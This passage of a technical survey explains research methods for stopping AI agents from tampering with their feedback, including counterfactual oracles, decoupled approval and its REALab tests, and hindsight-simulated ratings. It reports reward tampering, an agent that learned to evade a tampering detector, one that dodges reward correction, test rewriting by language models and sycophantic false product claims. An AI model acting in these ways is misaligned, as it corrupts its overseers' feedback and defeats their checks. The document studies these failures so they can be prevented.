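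Arthur would also have to learn what Hugh approves of, and examples of a particular person approving of an action are much scarcer than examples of one event leading to another. In the version of the proposal that learns from examples, Hugh can rate any action at any time, including one Arthur did not take. But if he mostly rated actions after Arthur had carried them out, the data could still include successful deceptions that Hugh had rated highly. Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

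A follow-up essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, closes that gap with an explicit procedure. A learning algorithm, A, proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system carries it out and gives A no score. In the remaining 1%, a second algorithm, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not challenge it, the system carries out the action, again without scoring A. If B does, a human operator examines the proposal and scores both algorithms +1 or −1, A for the action and B for the decision to challenge it. The system then discards the action and asks A for a new one.

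So the system never carries out an action that A is scored on, and an action that would rewrite the operator's records cannot raise its own score by doing so. The procedure also uses little human time per decision. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 100 reach B, and the operator sees only those that B challenges. But each review might be long, since the operator can call on further agents for help.

The operator still has to read a description of the action, and the description could be misleading or even threatening. Christiano's proposal therefore depends on three hopes:

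- The system can explain its actions nearly as well as it can choose them.
- An operator with AI assistants can judge those explanations.
- No proposal can subvert the people or software evaluating it.

The first hope looks hard to achieve even for simple tasks. As Christiano points out, training a drone to fly well is much easier than training it to explain each motor command. An earlier version of the procedure included a less intelligent filter to protect the operator, but Christiano dropped it after concluding that the more capable algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter. He wrote that programmers could implement the scheme with existing methods but that it would perform below the state of the art in most domains. Neither essay reports an experiment.

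### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, though its answers can still change the world. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions about a company might do best by predicting that the company will thrive, so that people invest and make the prediction come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it and give it the maximum reward.

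Their solution, the *counterfactual oracle*, works as follows:

1. People ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With some small probability, the system erases the answer.
3. If it does not, it shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated scorer waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

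The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read its answer. It can increase its expected reward only by being accurate when nobody reads the answer. Because it must answer before the erasure takes place, it gives the same answer in both cases, so people read an answer that the oracle had reason to make accurate.

The scorer has to use a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one under which the best answer is the oracle's honest expectation of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², whose expected value is

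−(variance of F) − (expected F − o)².

The answer o does not affect the first term, and the second is largest when o equals the expected value. For example, if a price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 scores −25 on average, while an answer of 20 scores −50. Because only erased answers count, this expected value is for a world in which nobody has read the answer.

This makes the oracle useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want a self-negating prophecy, one that fails to come true because they acted on it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would have reason to avoid such prophecies. A counterfactual oracle can describe the disaster that would happen if nobody received the warning.

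When people do read the answer, it may turn out to be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this in a small experiment where a neural network with 128 hidden units predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a published prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. An oracle scored on its published predictions could be exactly right by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, and its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. The experiment confirms that the scoring works as designed for a simple predictor, but it does not test the safety claim, because the network had no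 means of planning a manipulation.

The design also needs many questions. If the system erases 1% of answers, it gets one training signal per 100 questions on average. Erasing more would speed up learning but waste more answers. Each erased answer must also stay secret until the true value is known, which takes three months for a three-month forecast.

The automated scorer must be able to settle each question without using the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if doctors still test the treatment when the system has erased its prediction. The scorer must also resist manipulation.

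The design also requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle can anticipate this, its best answer is a forecast for a world in which people have read the second oracle's prediction, and the separation breaks down. The same could happen unintentionally if several organisations ran counterfactual oracles that erased their answers at different times. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise concludes that the safety of these designs depends on how multiple oracles interact, on the exact counterfactual, and on how the model represents it internally. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement.

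*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the idea as two parallel worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the second, so it gains nothing by influencing the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. People can read every real answer, but the answers' safety and usefulness depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

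Christiano's procedure and the counterfactual oracle both score only outputs that they prevent from taking effect. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues later described their decoupled approval algorithm, which they tested on a platform called REALab, as closely related to both.

### Judging plans by the reward function held now

An agent that can simulate the results of its plans allows a different separation. Suppose that f₁ is the agent's reward function now, that f₂ and f₃ are the functions it will have at the next two steps, and that S₂ and S₃ are the states it expects to reach. A standard agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

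f₂(S₂) + f₃(S₃) + …

If the agent can edit its reward function, it can raise this total by making f₂ and f₃ more generous. Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent instead maximises

f₁(S₂) + f₁(S₃) + …

The plan still has to produce good states, but they have to be good according to the function the agent has now.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip either value by stepping on a certain tile. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values.

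Suppose there are two rocks worth +1 each and one diamond worth −1. A standard agent can earn 2 per step by delivering only the rocks, but it can earn 3 per step by first changing the value of diamonds to +1 and then delivering everything. A current-reward-function agent evaluates that plan with the initial function, under which delivering everything is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 per step, so it has no reason to make the change.

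The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. If the user fixes the reward function, the agent will later remove the rocks and fetch the diamond, which is a bad outcome by its current function. An agent that takes this into account will walk around the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues contrast this agent with one that plans as if it would always follow its current function. The second agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects the diamond as intended. They suggest choosing between the two according to whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. In most training, being able to correct mistakes seems more valuable, because designers often get the reward function wrong at first.

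The 2021 paper's guarantee has conditions even for the agent that accepts correction. The reward function must score states of the world, not the future reward function itself. It must also be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect it, an agent might gain by changing its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

The method also does not by itself stop an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues address this with Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the raw camera image. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

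The need to simulate and score plans is a substantial restriction for current training methods. A policy that repeats whatever earned a high reward compares no plans, so it gets no protection. Everitt and colleagues worked out how ideal agents would behave in the grids and supplied pseudocode, but left empirical tests to later work. They also left open how to choose a good reward function, and an agent that faithfully maximises a mistaken current function will collect rocks until somebody corrects that function.

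The 2021 paper suggests that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use the idea, in 2007, for hypothetical machines able to rewrite their own code. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) instead traces it through Daniel Dewey in 2011 to Nick Hay in 2005. Drawing on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, the essay presents Christiano's proposal as the same idea applied to a human supervisor. Just as an agent that judges plans by its current reward function rejects a plan to edit that function, an agent that judges plans by its supervisor's current views rejects a plan to brainwash the supervisor.

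The human version is harder because a real supervisor cannot inspect the billions of plans that a capable agent might consider, whereas an agent can run its current reward function on any number of imagined plans. The agent would need a learned imitation of the supervisor, which is itself a proxy and open to the same overoptimisation as any other reward model. Even a perfect imitation would have only the supervisor's knowledge, so it could not judge a plan that relied on physics the supervisor had never heard of. The essay cites human pride as evidence that the arrangement is possible in principle, since people who pride themselves on honesty often won't deceive someone they admire, even to win that person's praise. The essay gives no method for training an AI system to do the same.

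## Decoupled approval: the algorithm, its proof and its test

Christiano's challenge procedure never carries out an action that it scores. This protects the scores, but the agent learns nothing from the actions it does carry out. With *decoupled approval*, the agent acts and learns at every step, but it learns from a rating of a second action, which it drew separately. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), proved a guarantee for it and used it to train neural networks. To their knowledge, their experiments were the first on tampering incentives in agents controlled by neural networks.

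### Acting on one draw and learning from another

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, gives an example. A personal assistant occasionally asks its user for a satisfaction rating, saves it to a file and trains on the file. If the assistant happens to overwrite the file with top marks, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the overwriting.

With decoupled approval, each training step works as follows:

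1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. The policy draws an action, a, and the agent carries it out.
3. The policy makes a second, independent draw, k. This is the *query action*. The agent doesn't carry it out, but asks the supervisor to rate it.
4. The action a brings about a new state, s′, in which the feedback channel may or may not still work properly. The rating of k reaches the agent through that channel.
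5. Training makes k more likely in state s, in proportion to the rating the agent received. A negative rating makes k less likely.

In symbols, the last step is

θ ← θ + α × (observed rating of k) × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ is the policy network's weights, α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the weights to make k more likely. If k and a were the same action, this would be the ordinary *policy gradient* update, so the method needs only a small change to existing training code.

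Suppose the assistant overwrites the file on a step where its query is about booking a train. Booking a train then gets the undeserved top mark. On another step, deleting the user's mail might get it. These marks teach the assistant the wrong things, but they don't favour overwriting over any other action. Sometimes the assistant will overwrite the file on a step where its query is also about overwriting, and overwriting will get the top mark. This does no harm on average, because queries about other actions get undeserved marks at the same rate.

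The agent never carries out the query action, so there are no later rewards to add up. The method therefore uses approval and sets the discount factor to zero. The supervisor only needs to give higher ratings to actions they would prefer, without estimating a total reward.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with having the supervisor rate every action before the agent carries it out, which they consider impractical. Decoupling gives similar protection without the wait, since the supervisor can rate queries later. It should also waste less feedback than the 2017 proposal for reports about randomly chosen states, because the queries concern situations the agent is actually in and actions it is likely to take. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes the approach more generally, treating the feedback mechanism as something the agent should have no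 reason to influence. Decoupled approval then evaluates each action as if a separate sample from the same policy had determined the mechanism's state.

### Why the corruption cancels

The guarantee depends on an assumption about what tampering can do:

observed rating of k = true rating of k + c(s′)

Here c(s′) is the corruption in the state the agent has just reached. For example, the agent might press a button that adds 10 points to every rating. The corruption can be any size and can depend on the action the agent carried out, but not on the action it asked about. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

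The proof shows that the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. Write g(k) for ∇ log π(k | s). The first step is to put the assumption into the update, which makes its average

average of [(true rating of k + c(s′)) × g(k)].

The second step splits this into

average of [true rating of k × g(k)] + (average of c(s′)) × (average of g(k)).

The corruption depends on the action a, and the direction g(k) depends on the action k. Because the policy draws a and k independently, the average of the corruption times g(k) equals the average corruption times the average of g(k). This step fails in ordinary training, where a and k are the same action.

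The third step shows that the average of g(k) is zero. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a change that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. In symbols,

Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The corruption term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is. What remains is the average update for true ratings.

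This result concerns the average direction of each update and does not prove that a neural network will end up with the best policy. Uesato and colleagues' proof that policy gradients reach the best policy requires extra mathematical conditions, which large networks don't meet in practice.

When the assistant asks about overwriting the file, the supervisor only has to see that this wouldn't help the user. Shah considers this a fairly weak requirement, since the supervisor doesn't need to penalise tampering or even know that it would affect the ratings. But the method doesn't correct ratings that are wrong to begin with, so if a supervisor sincerely prefers flattery, decoupled approval will train the agent to flatter.

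### A worked example

The paper's appendix contains an example small enough to work through by hand. The agent has two actions, honest work and tampering. The supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0. Whenever the agent carries out tampering, the next rating goes up by 10, whatever it is about. There are four possible combinations:

| | Query about honest work | Query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
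| Agent works honestly | 1 | 0 |
| Agent tampers | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the feedback is always about the action the agent has just taken, so the agent receives only two of these numbers, 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, and learns to tamper.

Decoupled training uses all four ratings. If the agent tampers half the time, queries about honest work get an average rating of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6, and queries about tampering get (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. Honest work averages 1 point higher, which is the true difference. The gap is the same for any probability of tampering p, because the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p.

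The cancellation happens only on average, and individual updates can be badly wrong. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of tampering. At even odds, a query about tampering changes the weight by 0.5 times the rating, and a query about honest work changes it by −0.5 times the rating (ignoring the step size). The four combinations of action taken and action queried then give updates of −0.5, −5.5, 0 and +5. Their average is −0.25, which correctly moves the weight away from tampering, but their standard deviation is about 3.7. The average would be twice its standard error only after roughly 900 samples. Ordinary training has an average update of +2.25 in the same situation, so it moves toward tampering much faster than decoupled training moves away from it.

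### The Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In the decoupled version, the estimate for the query action moves part of the way towards the rating the agent received. This update alone is not enough, because the policy changes during training.

Suppose that the agent in the example tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% of the time in the second half. The average ratings are then:

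- first half: 10 for honest work and 9 for tampering
- second half: 2 for honest work and 1 for tampering

Honest work is rated 1 point higher than tampering in each half. But the agent asks mostly about tampering in the first half, when ratings are inflated, and mostly about honest work in the second, when they aren't. Over all of training, honest work averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and tampering averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Tampering therefore looks much better, even though the two draws from the policy in each pair were independent.

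The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, and the two halves of training count equally for both actions. The averages become (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, as in the case with even odds. The policy gradient already includes this division (∇ log π = ∇π / π), so it needs no correction.

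Uesato and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval, so the agent ends up preferring the right action. The proof covers agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action, not neural networks.

A simulation of the two-action example also ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting points. Decoupled Q-learning preferred the honest action for more than 80% of the steps in 98% of runs. That share of runs fell to 15% without the correction and to zero without decoupling. For policy gradients, the share was 95% with decoupling and zero without it. The failures with decoupling came from starting points so unfavourable that the agent hardly ever tried honest work.

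A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. A run counted as a success if the agent earned at least 80% of what the supervisor's own policy would have earned. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while the version without decoupling succeeded on 35%. The problems were designed to satisfy the proof's assumption, so the test mainly shows that the noise is manageable in small problems.

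### Tampering that raises only its own rating

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if there are *self-aggrandising actions*, which raise only their own ratings. Persuasion is a plausible example. An assistant that convinces its user that persuasive messages are valuable raises the rating of persuasive messages, but probably not of booking trains.

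Suppose that, in the worked example, tampering adds 10 points only to ratings of tampering. Queries about honest work now always get 1. Queries about tampering get 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, so their average is 10p:

| Probability of tampering | Average rating of honest work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

While the probability of tampering is below 10%, decoupled training favours honesty and on average makes tampering rarer. Above 10%, it makes tampering more common, which raises tampering's average rating further. This is still better than ordinary training, where honesty is rated 1 and tampering 10 whatever the probability.

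In general, the threshold is the true difference between the ratings divided by the size of the boost. With a boost of 1,000 points, training would favour honesty only if the probability of tampering were below 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could still hold with self-aggrandising actions if the agent is unlikely enough to take them at each step, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work. The example supports this, but a developer who doesn't know how large the boost could be can't tell how rare tampering has to be. A new policy that chooses evenly among five actions, one of which is tampering, would start by tampering 20% of the time, which is above the threshold in this example.

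Other violations of the assumption are less serious. If tampering replaces every rating with a 10, for instance, honest work gets an average rating of (1 − p) + 10p and tampering gets 10p. Honest work still rates higher, but only by 1 − p, so the agent learns more slowly the more it tampers, and learns nothing if it always tampers.

### REALab and the Unlock Door task

Simulated environments normally deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch, so they can't be used to study tampering. The DeepMind researchers therefore built the platform described in *REALab* (2020), where feedback passes through physical objects in the simulated world. The platform was internal when Kumar and colleagues announced it, so other researchers could not simply rerun the experiments.

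In these experiments, a *register* consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them represents a number. The feedback function writes a rating by setting the distance, and the agent's learning algorithm reads the rating by measuring that distance. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading in the episode.

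In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent controls a character with a first-person view of a large room. The room contains small apples worth 1 point each, and a second room contains a large apple worth 10. The agent unlocks the door to the second room by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the rating written to the register and the rating the agent read from it ever differed by more than 10.

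The experiments used a neural network in place of a human supervisor. The researchers first trained an agent on the true rewards, delivered through a secure channel, and then used its value estimates to rate the other agents' actions. Each rating was the estimated value of the query action minus the average estimated value of all available actions. The researchers did not design the ratings to discourage tampering.

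| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
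| Secure channel (no gain from tampering) | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent, which had the secure channel, had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental bumps. Decoupled policy gradients matched this rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered twice as often, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that the importance-sampling correction may work less well with neural networks.

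Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came before decoupling was added. The standard agent also used a form of Q-learning, so the closest comparison is with the Q-learning rows. In that comparison, switching to myopic training on approval reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling with the correction reduced it to 12%. The first change both shortened the optimisation horizon and replaced the rewards with ratings from a network that had already learned the task, so the table can't separate the effect of myopia from the effect of better feedback.

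The agents' behaviour helps explain the two steps. An agent trained on approval without decoupling gathered apples as intended until it came across a register, which it threw to get a high rating before going back to gathering apples. Because its training was myopic, it had no reason to look for registers, but it threw those it came across, while the decoupled agent walked past them.

For policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between training runs, so this is probably a real effect. Return increased from 13.4 to 13.7, but this may be noise, since returns varied by up to 1 point between runs. The two versions seem to have done the task about equally well.

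In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collected good objects and avoided bad ones. This time the researchers trained the simulated supervisor to avoid tampering. Agents trained with standard reinforcement learning still tampered in 68% of episodes, but every agent trained on approval tampered in only 1% to 3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may therefore add little when the supervisor already steers the agent away from tampering, and the case for it depends on situations where the supervisor doesn't know what tampering looks like.

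### The detector that the agent learned to bypass

The obvious alternative is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They then trained a standard agent with a penalty proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded 50%.

In a test beforehand, the detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent not used in its training. Adding it to the agent with the secure channel, which had little reason to tamper, also reduced tampering from 6% to 2%.

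When feedback went through the registers, however, the agent eventually learned to evade the detector. It spun around between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas an ordinary tampering agent moved one block straight to its target position. The detector didn't recognise the new pattern of movement. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off.

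This is Goodhart's law applied to the safeguard. The detector was accurate until agents were trained against it, which produced behaviour it misclassified. A decoupled agent is not trained to evade the detector. If it finds a trick the detector would miss, the trick earns no more credit than any other action, so training does not favour it. Uesato and colleagues recommend using both methods, so that the detector discourages the tampering it can recognise and decoupling removes the reward for the rest.

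### What the test leaves open

Each figure in the table is an average over only two training runs, except those for standard reinforcement learning, where tampering varied by 20% across three runs. These runs are enough to show a large gap between standard training and the rest, but they give only a rough idea of the smaller differences.

REALab also doesn't test the harder kinds of tampering. Moving a block shifts the reading by an amount that has little to do with the action in the query. Uesato and colleagues say that their assumption doesn't hold exactly in REALab, so the results show some robustness to violations of it. But the agent had no easy way to raise only the ratings of block-moving, and this self-aggrandising kind of tampering could reverse the result.

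The supervisor is perhaps the largest gap between the experiment and real use. The agents trained for about 100 million steps with a rating at each one, which would take a person more than three years at one rating per second without a break. The paper cites other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, which suggests that far fewer ratings might be enough. But in those methods people rated what the agent was doing at the time, which is easier.

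In decoupled approval, the supervisor has to rate a query action that the agent didn't take. A recording shows only what followed from the action it did take. Small actions are hard to rate this way, since few people could say whether a robot should have turned one joint two degrees further. People could more easily rate larger actions, such as going to a particular place, and Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to work at this level. But a larger action also gives the agent more room to tamper within a single step, which makes decoupling more important.

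It is also hard to decide what the rating should assume about the agent's future behaviour. The simulated supervisor rated actions roughly as if the agent would act optimally afterwards. However, a chess sacrifice that is the best move for a player who will follow it up correctly can be a blunder for one who won't. Ideally the ratings would reflect the agent's current ability, but then the supervisor would have to keep adjusting them as the agent improved.

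Shah raises a different objection. REALab resets the blocks after each episode, so no damage is permanent, but outside a simulation an agent might corrupt its feedback for good. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, so it only makes a difference after the agent has tampered at least once, by accident or while exploring. This is acceptable if each instance does little harm, but even one might be too many if the agent could rewrite the source code of its reward function. Shah adds that the case for decoupling might be stronger for future systems that reason about their incentives in advance, since they might never tamper if they had nothing to gain.

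### Language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. This may be partly because the method doesn't fit the usual ways of training these models. A chatbot's action is a piece of text, which the supervisor has to read in order to rate it. A misleading answer can mislead the supervisor even if no one sends it to a user. The query action can therefore influence its own rating without being carried out, and drawing a second answer doesn't prevent this.

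The method is more useful for agents that run commands, because the damage comes from running them. But developers usually score such agents by running their programs, and decoupled approval needs ratings for actions that nobody has run. If the developers ran the query action in a separate copy of the environment, the action could tamper with the tests there and raise its own score. So they would need a person or another model to judge the command from its text.

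Researchers could test decoupled approval on many known cases of tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model has write access to its own evaluator while training on programming problems. The model rewrites the test function, replacing the real checks with print statements that always pass. But the paper's remedy acts on the model's internal representations and leaves the feedback arrangement unchanged.

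In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simpler kind of decoupling. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. When Llama's own grades determined its reward on a summarisation task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model with an external reward and no self-grading reached accuracy of about 0.20.

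Cutting the link between self-grades and reward reduced the inflation on summarisation but did not eliminate it. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining gap to ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap disappeared once the grades no longer determined the reward. This is good evidence that the link to reward caused much of the inflation. But the experiment relied on an external score that the model couldn't influence, and decoupled approval is meant for cases where no such score exists.

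*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares training language models on final answers with training them on the reasoning that leads to those answers. It describes decoupled approval as "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback". A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained on full worked solutions. But when the first model's final answer was correct, its reasoning still contained mistakes in 19.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the second. This supports giving feedback on individual steps when the reasoning matters. The experiment did not test whether such feedback prevents tampering, because the models had no way to interfere with their evaluation.

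*MONA* (2025) tested myopic training with approval on language models. It describes decoupled approval as having a similar aim but stronger assumptions and a "more conceptual" implementation. It also reports that reward hacking returned with a loosely related method, which rated each action by letting a frozen model finish the task.

Some recent work instead tries to make the feedback impossible to corrupt. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a verifier without network access checks each requirement of a task against evidence that the agent cannot write, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it meets every requirement. Before developers use a task for training, two honest solutions must score 1 and a set of scripted cheats must score 0. If the agent cannot tamper with the evidence, the developers don't need decoupling, and they avoid the problem of rating actions that never happened. But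 they have to turn everything they want into checkable requirements, whereas a supervisor in decoupled approval can prefer one action to another without doing so.

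## Judging advice by simulated outcomes: hindsight feedback

Decoupled approval is a poor fit for chatbots, because a misleading answer can also mislead the person who rates it. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rater still reads the answer, but sees a simulation of what would happen to someone who acted on it before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton University proposed the method in *RLHS* (2025) and published the work in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

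### Why immediate ratings reward unfounded optimism

A user who rates advice as soon as a conversation ends has to predict how well the advice will work, and bases that prediction mainly on what the assistant has just said. The assistant can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the user expect more from the same advice.

In one simulated scenario, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but the three on offer had only 4K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that options A and C had 8K. The customer bought A for $1,021, pleased to have saved $465 compared with C. An assistant trained with hindsight said that none of them had 8K, and the customer bought nothing. When the conversations ended, the first customer seemed better off.

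Liang and colleagues call this pattern *positive illusion*, which means inventing or exaggerating an option's good features and leaving out or playing down the bad ones. On their project page, they add that an assistant can raise its reward by influencing the evaluator's emotions.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The proposal separates the state of the world after a conversation, s, from the user's state of mind, z. For example, s includes whether a television really has 8K resolution, and z includes the user's beliefs about the television. The user acts on z, and the result depends on s. The expected utility, EU(s, z), is the average total benefit to the user over the next N steps, with later benefits discounted by γ.

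The *foresight value* is the utility that the user expects:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

The *hindsight value* of a particular course of events is the benefit it brought, r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺr_N. Nobody knows in advance which course events will take, so the method aims for the *expected hindsight value*. This uses the beliefs of a *world model*, a model that simulates what would happen after an action:

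expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs, P(s)

In the first formula, the user's state of mind affects both what they do and the outcome they expect, while in the second it affects only what they do. The second formula has to keep that effect because advice should get credit for changing people's decisions.

For example, suppose a catalogue doesn't list a television's resolution, and 20% of such televisions have 8K. For a customer who wants 8K, buying a television that has it is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant claims that the television has 8K, the customer might be 95% sure of it, expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from buying it, and buy it. If the assistant admits that the resolution isn't listed, the customer expects 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 from buying it and doesn't buy it. The foresight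 values are 0.90 for the unfounded claim and 0 for the honest reply. The expected hindsight values are −0.60 and 0, so the honest reply scores higher in hindsight. This holds even if the world model has no information about this particular television's resolution, as long as its estimate of 20% is about right.

The formula also shows what hindsight can miss. A false claim that changes nobody's decision leaves the expected hindsight value as it was.

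### From advice to rating

Training data come from pairs of simulated shopping trips:

1. A customer with a fixed requirement talks to the assistants of two stores that offer the same products.
2. After each conversation, the customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement. It doesn't see the conversation.
4. The customer learns the outcome and picks the store with the more satisfying service.
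5. Training makes replies like the preferred store's more likely.

Ordinary immediate feedback uses the same steps without the third, so the customer picks a store without knowing how the purchases turned out.

In one pair of conversations, the customer needs a cordless vacuum cleaner. The first store's assistant says that the power type of options A and B isn't specified and that C has a cord, so none of them fits. The customer buys nothing. The second store's assistant says that A and B are cordless but have a short battery life, and the customer buys B for $282. Immediately afterwards, the second store seems more helpful. If B turns out to have a cord, the customer has good reason to prefer the first store.

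The world model shouldn't see the conversation because a language model that reads "B is cordless" is likely to simulate a cordless B, which would then confirm the claim. If the conversation is left out, the assistant can't improve a simulated outcome by talking up the product. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the world model's errors, even if that model is inaccurate.

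This conclusion is too strong if it means that the errors are harmless, because the assistant still influences which purchase the world model simulates. Suppose the world model wrongly assumes that all expensive televisions have 8K. An assistant that steers customers towards expensive televisions will get good simulated outcomes, and training will reinforce the steering. The simulation is still a proxy, and training can exploit its mistakes even though the assistant can't alter it. The developers of MONA object more broadly to grading actions by their outcomes, because this can reinforce strategies that the evaluator doesn't understand.

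Simulation is a form of delayed feedback. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues describe hindsight as delaying the rating until the user has experienced most of the consequences. When a model simulates those consequences, the delay exists only within the simulation, so the rating can follow within seconds. Waiting for real consequences would take longer and expose people to bad advice during training.

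It is unclear how much the world model had to predict in the main experiments. According to the paper's first version, the system gives the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome". According to the later version, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the outcomes, but the reported scores are the same. Each product came with a list of features, so simulating an outcome may have required little more than checking that list.

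### What the error bound covers

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and the advice may have consequences after that point. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error. If the benefit at each step lies between r_min and r_max, then stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

The proof bounds the total effect of the steps the simulation left out. At each omitted step, the two assistants' results can differ by at most r_max − r_min, discounted by γ^(N+1) at the first omitted step, γ^(N+2) at the next, and so on. These discounts sum to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

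The theorem then applies this limit to a person choosing between two outcomes. It assumes that the larger the gap between the outcomes, the more often the person prefers the better one, following the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that this curve has its standard steepness, γ is 0.9, benefits vary by at most 1 per step, and the true gap is 0.5. Someone who could see the whole future would then prefer the better outcome 62% of the time.

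| Steps simulated (N) | Largest error in the gap | Chance of preferring the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0–100% |
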